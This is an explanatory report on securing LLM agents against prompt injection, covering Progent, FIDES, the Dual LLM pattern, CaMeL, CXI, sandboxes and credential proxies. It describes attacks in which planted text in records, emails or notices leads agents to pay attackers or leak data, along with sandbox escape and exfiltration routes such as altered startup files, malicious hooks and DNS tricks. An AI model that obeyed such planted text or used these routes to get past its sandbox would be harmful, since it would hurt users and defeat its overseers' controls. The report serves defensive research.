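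Progent writes its policy from the latest user message, so compacting the conversation can lead it to permit an action it had blocked. In one example, a user asks a banking agent about March spending, and a transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user asked only for information. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and Progent writes a new policy that permits one transfer, to the attacker.

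Progent's software normally writes the initial policy once per session, which would prevent this failure. Fei and colleagues had it write a new policy for each request, because the agent completed a second task in only 7 of 60 sessions when the policy was fixed at the start, compared with 41 of 60 when Progent wrote a new one. Their results therefore apply to a modified Progent, though one better suited to long conversations.

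An attack can work even if the user has given the correct bank account. In another test, the user stated the landlord's account and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which listed a different account as ordinary information. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary that compaction produced allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when GPT-4o wrote the policies and 59% when GPT-5.5 did. Policies based on the user's messages never allowed this payment.

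A better summary can't fully solve this. The newer summarising models marked planted instructions as suspicious in 219 of 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely marked false data. An account number on a forged notice looks like one on a real notice. Fei and colleagues express this as a limit. Let *p*ₗ be the probability that a policy permits payment to the account in a legitimate record, and *p*ₐ the probability that it permits payment to the account in an attacker's record. For any system that sees only text and not who wrote it,

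*p*ₗ − *p*ₐ ≤ TV(*L*, *A*).

*L* and *A* are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any single event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The system's decision depends only on the text, so the probability of any decision can differ between the cases by at most TV. If an attacker imitates real notices perfectly, TV is 0, and a system that pays half the accounts on real notices will also pay half of those on forgeries.

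Removing account numbers from the summary doesn't solve the problem either. When Fei and colleagues tried this, 41% of the resulting banking policies still permitted the attacker's transfer, usually because they left the recipient unrestricted.

In their solution, the agent still reads the summary, but the policy writer receives only the user's original messages and the output of any tools the developer trusts. Software adds a cryptographic tag to each of these items when it arrives, then checks that every item is genuine, in order and present before the policy writer uses them. Checking for missing items matters because an attacker might otherwise remove a message in which the user cancelled a payment. If any check fails, the new policy permits nothing, so an attacker can stop the agent from working but can't write its permissions.

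Without this protection, 7 attacks succeeded after compaction in 40 test conversations, but none succeeded with it while the agent was reading the summary. Some policies still permitted the attacker's payment because the user's request hadn't specified a recipient. The system also treats text that a user pastes into a message as the user's own. If a user asks the agent to pay whatever account a notice gives, the system still needs a way to verify who wrote the notice.

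A capability that the runtime already holds avoids much of this difficulty, because a summary can't change a record outside the conversation. In the folder example, h1 gives the same access before and after compaction. New capabilities need more care, because a runtime that creates them from a summary could make the same mistake as the modified Progent. CapScope sets its ceiling before the agent reads any file contents, and PORTICO makes grants only under rules already in the contract. AgentCap's decisions also depend on knowing where each argument came from, and the paper leaves tracking this through summaries to future work.

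## How can labels on data limit what untrusted text may cause?

AgentCap refuses a sensitive argument that comes only from untrusted content, so it must track where each value came from. An account number copied from a bill is easy to trace, but a summary is harder because the model may have drawn on anything in the conversation. Information-flow control handles this by attaching labels to data and computing a label for anything a program derives from it. The technique dates from the 1970s, and Costa and colleagues apply it to agents in FIDES, a system that checks labels before each tool call.

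### How labels combine

An integrity label records whether data comes only from trusted sources, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. In the simplest scheme, data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind. A report based on a trusted file and an untrusted web page is therefore untrusted.

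A confidentiality label can also list the permitted readers. Suppose A, B and C may read a budget, while B, C and D may read a staffing plan. An agent that writes a report from both may send it only to B and C, because the report could reveal the contents of either document.

An integrity label can likewise list everyone who may have written the data. When data is combined, the result's label includes everyone on the original lists, because any of them could have influenced the result.

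| Label | Data combined | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | trusted and untrusted | untrusted |
| Confidentiality | public and secret | secret |
| Permitted readers | {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} | {B, C} |
| Possible writers | {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} | {A, B, C, D} |

Labels that combine in this way form a lattice. Write *x* ⊑ *y* when label *y* is at least as restrictive as label *x*. The join of two labels, *x* ⊔ *y*, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A shorter list of readers is more restrictive, so the join of two such lists is their intersection:

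{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A join is never less restrictive than the labels it combines, so an agent can't remove a restriction by mixing data. FIDES gives each item an integrity label and a confidentiality label, and joins the two kinds separately.

The tools supply the first labels. A tool can label its whole result or label each field separately, so an email's timestamp can be trusted while its body is not. The developer's instructions and the user's request normally start as trusted and public. All later labels depend on these, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that a wrong label at the start undermines the rest.

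### Two rules and three emails

FIDES has two basic policies for tool calls, which Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, call trusted action and permitted flow:

- **Trusted action:** a consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if the model decided on it in a trusted context, meaning that everything it had read was trusted. A strict version also requires every argument to be trusted.
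- **Permitted flow:** a call may send data out only if everyone who would receive it is a permitted reader.

Enforcing only permitted flow limits where data can go, but doesn't stop an attacker from steering the agent. Enforcing only trusted action lets the agent send secret data to an outsider if nothing untrusted influenced the decision, on the assumption that the user intended it.

Suppose the assistant that summarises project emails for the user's manager finds three of them. FIDES can infer the readers of an email from its sender and recipients, which gives these labels:

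| Email | Integrity of the body | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's progress report | untrusted | user, Ben, manager |
| Carla's progress report | untrusted | user, Carla, manager |
| The attacker's email | untrusted | user, attacker |

After the model reads the reports from Ben and Carla, only the user and the manager may read anything it writes. After it reads the attacker's email, only the user may.

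The model may now follow the planted instruction and request an email to the attacker's address. The trusted action policy blocks the call because the context is untrusted. The permitted flow policy also blocks it, because the attacker isn't a permitted reader of the other emails. Neither policy depends on recognising the instruction as an attack.

Both policies also block the summary, because the context is still untrusted when the model tries to write to the manager, and the manager isn't a permitted reader of the attacker's email. With these labels, a stranger can block the user's task by sending one email that mentions the project.

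### Why one email affects everything that follows

Software can't reliably tell which parts of the conversation influenced the model's choice, so FIDES assumes that all of them did. If the messages have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, it gives the model's output the label

ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ.

One untrusted message makes this label untrusted, and trusted messages cannot change it back. Security researchers call this taint. Narisetty and colleagues trace it to Biba's integrity model, in which a program that reads low-integrity data drops to that level and can no longer write to anything above it.

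Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) base their advice in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* on a similar assumption. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger a consequential action. In a blog post of the same title about the paper, Willison (2025) recommends assuming that anyone who gets text into the conversation fully controls what the model does next.

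This is often too pessimistic, because most emails have no effect on most tool calls. Costa and colleagues mention research that looks for a smaller set of messages and regenerates the answer from those alone, so that the answer gets a less restrictive label. FIDES instead keeps untrusted text out of the conversation.

### Hiding text in variables

When a tool returns data that would taint the conversation, FIDES stores the data and shows the model a variable name in its place. Suppose the user asks the agent to send their latest three emails to a colleague on Slack:

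1. The model requests the emails.
2. FIDES stores the untrusted parts and gives the model a name for each one.
3. The model requests a Slack message to the colleague, with the names in place of the text.
4. FIDES replaces the names with the stored text, checks the labels and sends the message.

The message contains untrusted text, but the model chose the tool and the recipient without reading any of it. FIDES can therefore apply a different rule to each part of the call, such as requiring a trusted recipient but allowing an untrusted message body.

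FIDES hides only what would make the conversation's label more restrictive. In its banking tests, the model could still see each transaction's amount and date, which were trusted, but not its description.

The planner, the part of the agent that chooses each step, can also request a variable's contents. FIDES then reveals the text and marks the conversation as untrusted.

### A second model without tools

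In the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in April 2023, a privileged model plans the work and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. The privileged model never reads that text. Ordinary software runs between the two models and gives the privileged model only variable names, so the privileged model can forward the text but can't summarise it.

FIDES gives the planner the quarantined model as a tool. In the email example, the planner calls it to summarise the three emails, receives the name of a variable that holds the summary, and requests an email to the manager with that variable as the body. The attacker's instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything.

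The summary still has a restrictive label because the quarantined model read all three emails, so the permitted flow policy alone would block the email. But for sending email, the FIDES tests used a rule that allows a call if it satisfies either policy. The planner was in a trusted context when it decided to write to the manager, so the email goes out and the user's task succeeds.

The attacker can still influence what the manager reads. Costa and colleagues note that a planted instruction could produce an empty summary. It could also produce a false one. A developer can prevent this by requiring trusted arguments as well, but then the agent can't send anyone a summary of untrusted email.

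The Dual LLM pattern doesn't by itself stop untrusted text from determining who receives an email. In one example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the quarantined model finds an email address in untrusted text and stores it in a variable, which the privileged model uses as the recipient. Whoever wrote the text chooses where the email goes, even though the privileged model never reads the text and the agent follows its plan exactly. A system that labels data, such as FIDES, can refuse a recipient labelled untrusted.

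### Answers of one bit

Sometimes the planner needs to know something about the text before it can choose the next step. Suppose the user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. Costa and colleagues describe how FIDES could do this:

1. The planner has the emails fetched into variables.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request and allows only "true" or "false" as an answer.
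3. It reads the answer.
4. If the answer is "true", it has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. It creates the event from that variable without reading the details.

The software that runs the quarantined model blocks any output that doesn't fit the answer's required format, a technique called constrained decoding. Planted text can still change "false" to "true", but it can't add a sentence addressed to the planner.

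FIDES includes the type of an answer in its label and orders the types by how much information they can carry. A yes or no can carry less than a choice from a list, which can carry less than free text. A policy can then allow a consequential call after the planner has read an untrusted yes or no, but refuse it after it has read untrusted free text. This is a limited form of endorsement, which means deciding to treat untrusted data as trusted.

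A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits. This limits how much information an attacker can send the planner, but it doesn't limit the damage an answer can do. If "true" leads to a payment, an attacker needs only one bit to cause it. The information also adds up across questions, so ten yes-or-no answers can lead to 1,024 different outcomes.

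Letting a quarantined model return short text is riskier than having it choose from a fixed list. For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having such a model turn untrusted documentation into a strictly formatted description, with method names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubts that this is safe, because a method name that short can still read as an instruction to delete files.

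### Tasks whose steps depend on the data

Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks by whether one plan works for all possible data. Let *D* be the set of states the user's mailbox, files and other data might be in, and let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete the task in state *d*. The task is data-independent if

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over every *d* in *D*.

A task is data-independent if at least one sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data contains. Forwarding the latest three emails is data-independent. So is summarising them, if the quarantined model counts as a tool, because the planner makes the same calls for any three emails. Creating an event only when someone has requested a meeting is data-dependent, because only some mailboxes require a call to the calendar.

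Data-dependent tasks are hard to secure because the planner has to read some text before it can choose the next step, and an attacker may have written that text. Restricted answers help if the planner can list the possible next steps in advance, but they don't help much with a to-do list that a manager emails to an employee, which could ask for almost anything. FIDES lets the planner read the list, but then treats the conversation as untrusted and refuses consequential calls. In Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, the planner can ask the user to endorse the list first.

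Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by hand:

| Setting | Data-independent | Data-independent with a quarantined model | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

Many of the data-dependent banking tasks require the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker wants the agent to do.

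### What explicit secrecy proves

FIDES can formally guarantee a property called explicit secrecy for confidential data. A path through a task is a particular sequence of planning steps and tool calls. Let *g* be the path's combined effect on the stored data. The path satisfies explicit secrecy if, for any two states of that data *d*₁ and *d*₂ that have the same public values, *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) also have the same public values, even if the secrets in *d*₁ and *d*₂ differ. No call on the path can then copy a secret, or anything a tool calculates from it, to a public place.

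The proof assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input. A model that samples its output also meets this assumption once its random draws are fixed.

Explicit secrecy doesn't cover what an agent reveals through its choice of actions. Suppose an agent reads a confidential email about a merger, then opens one public web page if the board approved the merger and a different page if it didn't. Neither request contains text from the email, but someone who can see the visitor logs learns the board's decision. The order of two calls can also reveal a secret. Costa and colleagues also leave out leaks through the timing of calls and the size of network messages.

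A stronger property, noninterference, requires that nothing an observer sees depends on the secrets. Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid every call with a public effect after any call that might have read a secret. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with the times when its user is free. The replies depend on a private calendar, so noninterference forbids them, even though sending them is the assistant's job.

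Dongol's alternative, relative security, compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't also learn from the reference agent. The calendar assistant passes even if a planted instruction makes it send the user's free times, because the attacker could have got the same information by asking for a meeting. It fails if the instruction also makes it send a password reset code.

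This definition supports a theorem. Suppose the software removes every tool that planted text could make the agent call, no later than the first time the agent reads untrusted text, and never restores them. The agent is then relatively secure for any plan, provided that each injection causes only one call and that when the model follows an injection doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. Removing the tools just before the agent reads a secret is too late, because the agent may already have private data in memory from an earlier session.

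The theorem covers the content and order of the messages an attacker receives, but not their timing. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves the exact text of a reply, and planted text makes the agent try to send a private value before the reply is due. The monitor allows this only if the value is identical to the approved text, in which case the reply goes out one step early. An attacker who can time the agent therefore learns whether the private value matches the approved text.

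Dongol checked the proofs with Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program. The proofs apply only to agents that commit to a plan before reading untrusted text. If an agent's model chooses each call as it goes, there is no reference agent to compare it with.

### FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, both of which are now old. The attacks used AgentDojo's fixed texts, in the version that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools. With GPT-4o, these attacks succeeded:

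| Planner | Without label checks | With label checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | 152 | 0 |
| Tool Filter | 20 | not tested |
| Variables only | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

Tool Filter has the model discard unneeded tools before it starts the task. "Variables only" hides untrusted text but has no quarantined model and no way to reveal what a variable contains. FIDES lets the planner reveal text, which is why some attacks succeed without the checks.

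These numbers exclude cases that Costa and colleagues removed after inspecting them. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with checks. Across all the planners, the removed cases included calls that the checks had blocked, harmless actions that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed only the agent's wording, for example by making it recommend a certain hotel. FIDES isn't meant to prevent this last kind of attack, but a user who follows the recommendation might still book the hotel the attacker chose.

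The zeros also depend on favourable labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a company wouldn't know in advance which fields its attackers would use.

For payments and other consequential calls, the policies checked whether the planner had chosen the call in a trusted context, but not whether the arguments were trusted. If a user asked the agent to pay a bill and the quarantined model took the account number from a forged one, the policies would allow the payment. Requiring a trusted account number would prevent this but, like AgentCap's rule, would also block payment of some genuine bills.

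The next table gives the task completion rate when there was no attack, with a simple average across the four settings:

| Model and planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o, basic, checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
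| o1, basic, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% | 84.0% |
| o1, basic, checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% | 44.4% |
| o1, FIDES, checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 60.8% |

Adding label checks to a basic planner halves its task completion rate. FIDES recovers 8 percentage points of the loss with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. With o1, its completion rate is still 23 points lower than an unprotected agent's.

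FIDES leaves tasks unfinished for different reasons in different settings. Without restricted answers or help from the user, it can be expected to complete only the data-independent tasks, which make up about 56% of banking tasks and 57% of Slack tasks. With o1 it came close to both figures, so a better model wouldn't add much there. In the workspace and travel settings, at least 90% of tasks are data-independent, and the model was the main problem. GPT-4o confused variable names, and in one Slack task it fetched a list of channels it didn't need, which tainted the conversation. The basic planner did better than FIDES only in travel, because the policies allowed many travel tools even in an untrusted context.

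Some tasks succeeded by luck. In one, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner chose a transaction because the amount was large, without reading the hidden description, and changed the password. In the travel setting, the version with only variables guessed the right hotel without seeing any ratings.

Costa and colleagues considered restricted answers unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks and didn't use them in these tests of FIDES, so the results don't show how well a yes-or-no answer works on tasks like the meeting request.

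### What untrusted text can still influence

The Dual LLM pattern is one of six designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend. None of them makes a model resist planted instructions. Each one restricts what those instructions can affect:

| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if the text arrives in a result |
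| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes the sequence of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data | The arguments that the plan leaves open, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model examines each document and returns a restricted answer | What happens to that document |
| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads the text and returns variables | The contents of the variables |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | The values that the program processes |
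| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt after the model has chosen an action | The action, but not the wording of the final reply |

Context minimisation is for cases where the user is the attacker, such as when a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a discount.

Map-reduce gives an attacker very little control. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. One model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Text in a malicious file can cause the file to be sent to accounts, but an attacker could do the same with a real invoice.

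Plan-then-execute offers less protection when the planned tools are powerful. Even if the plan contains only a command to find files and a command to move them, planted text may lead the agent to find confidential files and move them to a public drive. The attacker can choose the files without adding a command to the plan.

All of these designs have difficulty when a user asks the assistant to answer a stranger's email with information from the user's recent messages. The quarantined model has to read both the stranger's email and private messages to draft the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that planted text could make the model hide additional private information in the draft, for example in invisible characters.

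Permitted flow would detect the problem, because the stranger isn't a permitted reader of the private messages, but it would also block an honest reply that drew on them. The rule FIDES used for email in its tests would allow both replies, because the user's own request led to the call. The labels show that private data is leaving, but not whether the user meant to share it.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, follows the code-then-execute pattern. According to Willison, the privileged model writes a program in a restricted language designed so that software can track tainted data from one step to the next. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL tags each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks the tags when the program calls a tool. CaMeL's term for these tags is "capabilities".

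According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL and FIDES differ mainly in how they handle data-dependent tasks. In CaMeL, they write, the plan can't depend on results the agent obtains while running. In FIDES, the planner can choose to read such a result, but doing so restricts what the agent can do afterwards.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% without a defence, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as much input and output text. They also report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated side channels in it, which leak information through the program's decisions. Explicit secrecy in FIDES does not cover this kind of leak.

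### Permission for a field, an effect and a call

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), also by the designer of PORTICO, proposes a more detailed check on individual calls. It addresses what Santos-Grueiro calls authority laundering, in which text that should serve only as evidence ends up determining what an agent does. For example, a coding agent may read an error log that an attacker can influence. The agent can reasonably use the log to learn which file failed, but the log shouldn't determine which tool the agent uses, whether someone has approved the change, or how often the agent may retry.

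The system, CXI, requires three kinds of permission before a call runs:

- **Fields.** Untrusted text can't fill a protected field directly. Trusted code can check a narrow value, such as a file path, and release it for one particular field. The agent can't then use that release for a different field, such as the name of a tool.
- **Effects.** Some arguments change how other software behaves, including program code and database commands. For a code change, CXI works out exactly what would happen to the project's files, and a validator has to approve that result.
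- **The call itself.** The agent needs a capability for making this call now, and the call uses it up. Planted text therefore can't cause an unauthorised repeat of a call whose arguments are all acceptable.

CXI ties the three permissions to one exact description of the action. If anything changes after the checks, such as the account the agent runs under or the version of the files, the permissions no longer match and the call fails.

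Untrusted text can still appear in a comment or a report, where CXI treats it as a quotation with no authority. If another agent later reads the comment, the text counts as untrusted again. Untrusted text can also shape a code change, since a bug report has to influence the fix. CXI therefore depends on the validator to recognise a harmful change, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that the validators are complete.

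In all 192 prepared cases, a check on the form of each call let an unauthorised action through, while CXI let none through. In a smaller comparison, a simplified check on where arguments came from stopped 12 of 20 attacks, and CXI stopped all 20. Santos-Grueiro built these cases to isolate the failures that CXI addresses, so the results show what each check adds but not how common such attacks are.

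In a test, live coding agents completed 231 of 400 tasks (58%), and no unauthorised field, effect or call got through. Of the 169 failures, 73 occurred because the software couldn't interpret the model's output, 61 because nothing had authorised the effect, and 35 because the agent made an authorised change that didn't complete the task.

Someone also has to classify every field of every tool correctly. The test policies covered 24 types of action with 149 fields, and an audit of the first version found 18 problems, nine of them serious. Some arguments that could change how software behaved weren't marked as such, and some rules accepted an approval written in ordinary language, which an attacker could have supplied.

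## What can the operating system, the network and credentials enforce?

CXI, like most of the designs so far, checks a tool call before it runs. That works well for a payment tool, because the arguments describe everything the call will do. But coding agents also have a tool that runs shell commands, and the text of a command may not show what it will do. If a developer lets an agent run `python report.py`, the program in that file, which the agent may have just written, could read a private key and send it to a stranger.

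CapScope has this gap when an agent runs pytest, because it can't control what a command does once it starts. NVIDIA's AI Red Team says in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* that attackers often exploit such gaps by using a permitted program to reach a restricted one.

Matching the text of a command is also unreliable. Claude Code lets users list commands to exempt from restrictions, but according to Anthropic, an entry for `docker` doesn't match a script that starts Docker, or the same program called by its full path. A missed match is safe in a list of exemptions because the restrictions stay on, but in a list of forbidden commands it would let the program run.

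The kernel, the core of the operating system, is better placed to enforce limits. Every program has to go through it to open a file or a network connection, however the program started. The kernel can therefore check every access, as Anderson required of a reference monitor, but it has no information about the task the access is for.

### How a process gives up ambient authority

Watson, Anderson and colleagues (2010), in *Capsicum*, describe a way for a Unix program to give up its ambient authority over the user's files:

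1. The program opens the files and folders it will need while it still has the user's access. For each one, the kernel gives it a numbered reference called a file descriptor.
2. The program can wrap a descriptor in a capability that allows only certain operations, chosen from about 60 rights. A capability made from another can't have more rights than the original.
3. The program calls `cap_enter`, and the kernel marks it as confined. Nothing can remove the mark, and every process the program starts inherits it.
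4. The kernel now refuses requests that refer to files by their global paths or to other processes by their numbers. The program can use only the references it already holds or later receives.

Suppose descriptor 4 is a capability for the folder `/lib`. The program can open `libc.so.7` inside that folder, but it can't open `/etc/passwd`, because a path alone no longer gives it access to a file. It also can't use `..` to reach the parent folder. Capsicum forbids `..` anywhere in a path, because two confined programs could otherwise rearrange folders during a lookup and escape.

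Confining tcpdump, a network tool with a history of security flaws, took about ten lines of code, and confining Chromium, the browser Chrome is based on, took about 100. Confinement slowed the compression program gzip by 2.4 milliseconds, regardless of file size.

Capsicum is harder to apply to an agent's shell. Watson and colleagues note that a programmer has to work out which resources a program needs and adapt it to run without the rest. An agent runs compilers, test suites and scripts that nobody has adapted. Claude Code and Codex instead use tools such as Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, which restrict unmodified programs. The restrictions also apply to every process a command starts, so a script can't escape them by launching another program.

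### Containers and virtual machines

Any such restricted environment is a sandbox. Anthropic compares four kinds, which differ mainly in how much of the host computer's kernel a malicious program can reach:

| Isolation | How it works | What an escape would require |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel restricts the files and network that chosen processes can use | A flaw in the host's kernel |
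| Container | Processes get their own view of files, other processes and the network | A flaw in the host's kernel |
| gVisor | A separate program handles most requests that would otherwise go to the kernel | A flaw in gVisor, then a way through its limited access to the kernel |
| Virtual machine | The agent runs on a separate kernel, with help from the processor | A flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine |

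These escapes are from a correctly configured sandbox. A container that can reach the control socket of Docker, the software that manages containers, effectively has access to the host and doesn't need to exploit a flaw.

Firecracker can start a lightweight virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. But a virtual machine protects only what is outside it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use any files, credentials and network access in its environment, and recommends separate environments for users who must not share data. NVIDIA recommends managing how long a sandbox lasts, because secrets and code from old tasks otherwise build up inside it.

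### A separate model for each app

Isolating programs doesn't help much if one model reads text from all of them. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) addresses this for assistants that use apps from outside developers. Each app runs in its own process, with its own model instance and memory. A central hub sends the user's request to the right app and passes messages between apps. Ordinary code handles these exchanges, rejects messages in the wrong format and asks the user for permission where needed.

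In one test, a user asked for the cheaper of two rides, and one app's description included an instruction to add $10 to the other app's fare. An assistant that shared one model between the apps followed the instruction. In IsolateGPT, the dishonest app's model never handled the other app's fare, and a separate model with no app attached compared the prices.

Isolation can also prevent accidental disclosure. In another test, a user gave a medical app details of recent heart surgery, then asked for a flight. Without isolation, the model shared by both apps passed the medical history to the travel app, whose description called for "personal user information". IsolateGPT prompted the user for permission before sharing the history, and the user refused.

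On a benchmark of 1,598 attacks, 20.2% succeeded against the shared-model assistant. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a permission request, which always carried a warning, so an attack could succeed only if the user ignored it. IsolateGPT is not designed to stop attacks within a single app, so a malicious email can still take over the email app's model. However, IsolateGPT asks the user before an app does anything irreversible, such as sending a message.

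The added delay was under 30% for about three-quarters of queries, but that figure depends heavily on the mix. Of the 103 test queries, 42 used no app at all:

| Type of query | Queries | Shared model | IsolateGPT | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Several apps working together | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

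Wu and colleagues report an overhead of 1.24× at the 90th percentile and 1.80× at the 95th. These figures must refer to added time, so a query at the 90th percentile took more than twice as long as before. On a sample of the queries, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run.

Nearly all the extra time in the multi-app tests went on planning and on retrieving data from memory, which happen both in the hub and in each app's process. The prototype wasn't optimised and started every app afresh, so a finished product could be faster. But the tests granted permissions automatically, so the timings leave out how long a person would take to decide.

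### Where data can go

File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic points out that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's login keys. An agent with unrestricted file access could alter a program that runs outside the sandbox, then use that program's network connection.

When Claude Code's sandbox is on, commands on Linux can't connect directly to the network. They can only contact a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays requests to permitted sites. A command that doesn't use the proxy can't connect, even to a permitted site.

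The list of permitted sites controls which sites an agent can send data to, but not whose account on those sites receives it. If a developer allows github.com, an agent could send private code to an attacker's GitHub account. Claude Code's proxy also relies on the site name that the program supplies, and by default it doesn't decrypt the traffic. Some hosting services run many sites behind the same servers, so a program may be able to name a permitted site and reach a different one. A proxy that decrypts traffic can catch this, but the sandbox then has to trust the proxy's certificate.

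DNS, the system that turns site names into numerical addresses, creates further gaps. A program can hide data in the names it looks up, so NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through trusted servers. An attacker can also point a name to a public address when the proxy checks it, then switch it to a computer inside the company. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that the network proxy in Codex, the company's coding agent, reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

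### NVIDIA's three required controls

NVIDIA treats three controls as mandatory for agents that run code:

| Control | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Block outbound connections except to known destinations | Stealing data, or giving an attacker a live command line on the computer |
| Block writes outside the project folder | Planting code that runs later outside the sandbox, or redirecting data through altered settings |
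| Block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are | Adding commands that the agent's own software runs outside the sandbox |

The second control matters because many files outside a project run automatically. For example, a shell runs its startup file with all of the user's access whenever the user opens a terminal. An agent that can edit this file can get its code run outside the sandbox without breaking out itself.

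The third control is necessary because some dangerous files are inside the project. Coding agents support hooks, which are commands that run automatically on events such as the user submitting a request. If an agent adds a malicious hook to a shared project, the hook can affect everyone who downloads a copy. NVIDIA therefore wants people to edit these files by hand, with no option to approve an agent's change.

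NVIDIA only recommends blocking reads outside the project. If an agent can't send data out, reading it does less harm, but the agent could still copy a secret into a project file that the developer later publishes. NVIDIA also leaves the risk of wrong or manipulated output to the user. An agent can write a security flaw into the source code without violating any of the three controls, because that is where it is supposed to work.

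### Whose rights should the agent have?

Operating systems and online services grant access to an identity, so someone has to decide which identity the agent uses. An agent with the user's login can do everything the user can, while one with its own account can do whatever that account allows. A service can also check both identities and allow only the actions permitted to both.

Suppose an employee may read the company's sales figures and their own private letters. The company assistant's account may read the sales figures and the payroll:

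| Identity | Sales figures | Private letters | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's login | allowed | allowed | refused |
| The agent's own account | allowed | refused | allowed |
| Both must be allowed | allowed | refused | refused |

The user's own login is the easiest credential to set up, but it lets the agent reach everything the user can, including things no task requires. Because they share the login, the service's logs also can't show whether the user or the agent took an action.

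A separate account fixes both problems and suits a job that no particular user starts, such as a nightly report. But when many employees share an assistant, a separate account recreates Hardy's confused deputy problem, because an employee who can't open the payroll can ask the assistant to read it out.

Requiring both sets of rights prevents this, as long as every request reliably identifies the employee as well as the agent. The same rule would have protected Tymshare's billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording statistics in a file that users couldn't write to. So if an agent needs to do something its users can't, it still needs a narrow right of its own to do it.

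None of these choices prevents an attack like the one on the email assistant if the attack uses only rights that the employee and the agent share.

### Tokens and the proxies that hold them

Online services often recognise a program by a token, a secret string that works for whoever has it. A short-lived token limits the damage from theft. If it expires after ten minutes, a thief who finds it in a log the next day can't use it. But as with AgentCap's tokens, expiry doesn't stop an attacker who acts at once, and it helps little if the sandbox can request new tokens.

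Another option is to remove secrets before the agent starts. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI makes secrets available only during environment setup. This works for a password needed to download a software package, but not for credentials to a service the agent uses throughout its task.

For those services, a proxy outside the sandbox can hold the token. Claude Code has an optional feature that works this way:

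1. The user specifies a token to protect and the sites that may receive it.
2. Commands in the sandbox see a placeholder instead of the token.
3. A command sends a request containing the placeholder.
4. The proxy decrypts the request, checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request on.

A stolen placeholder is useless without the proxy. But the list of sites in the first step is optional, and if the user omits it, the proxy will send the real token to any site on the general list of permitted sites.

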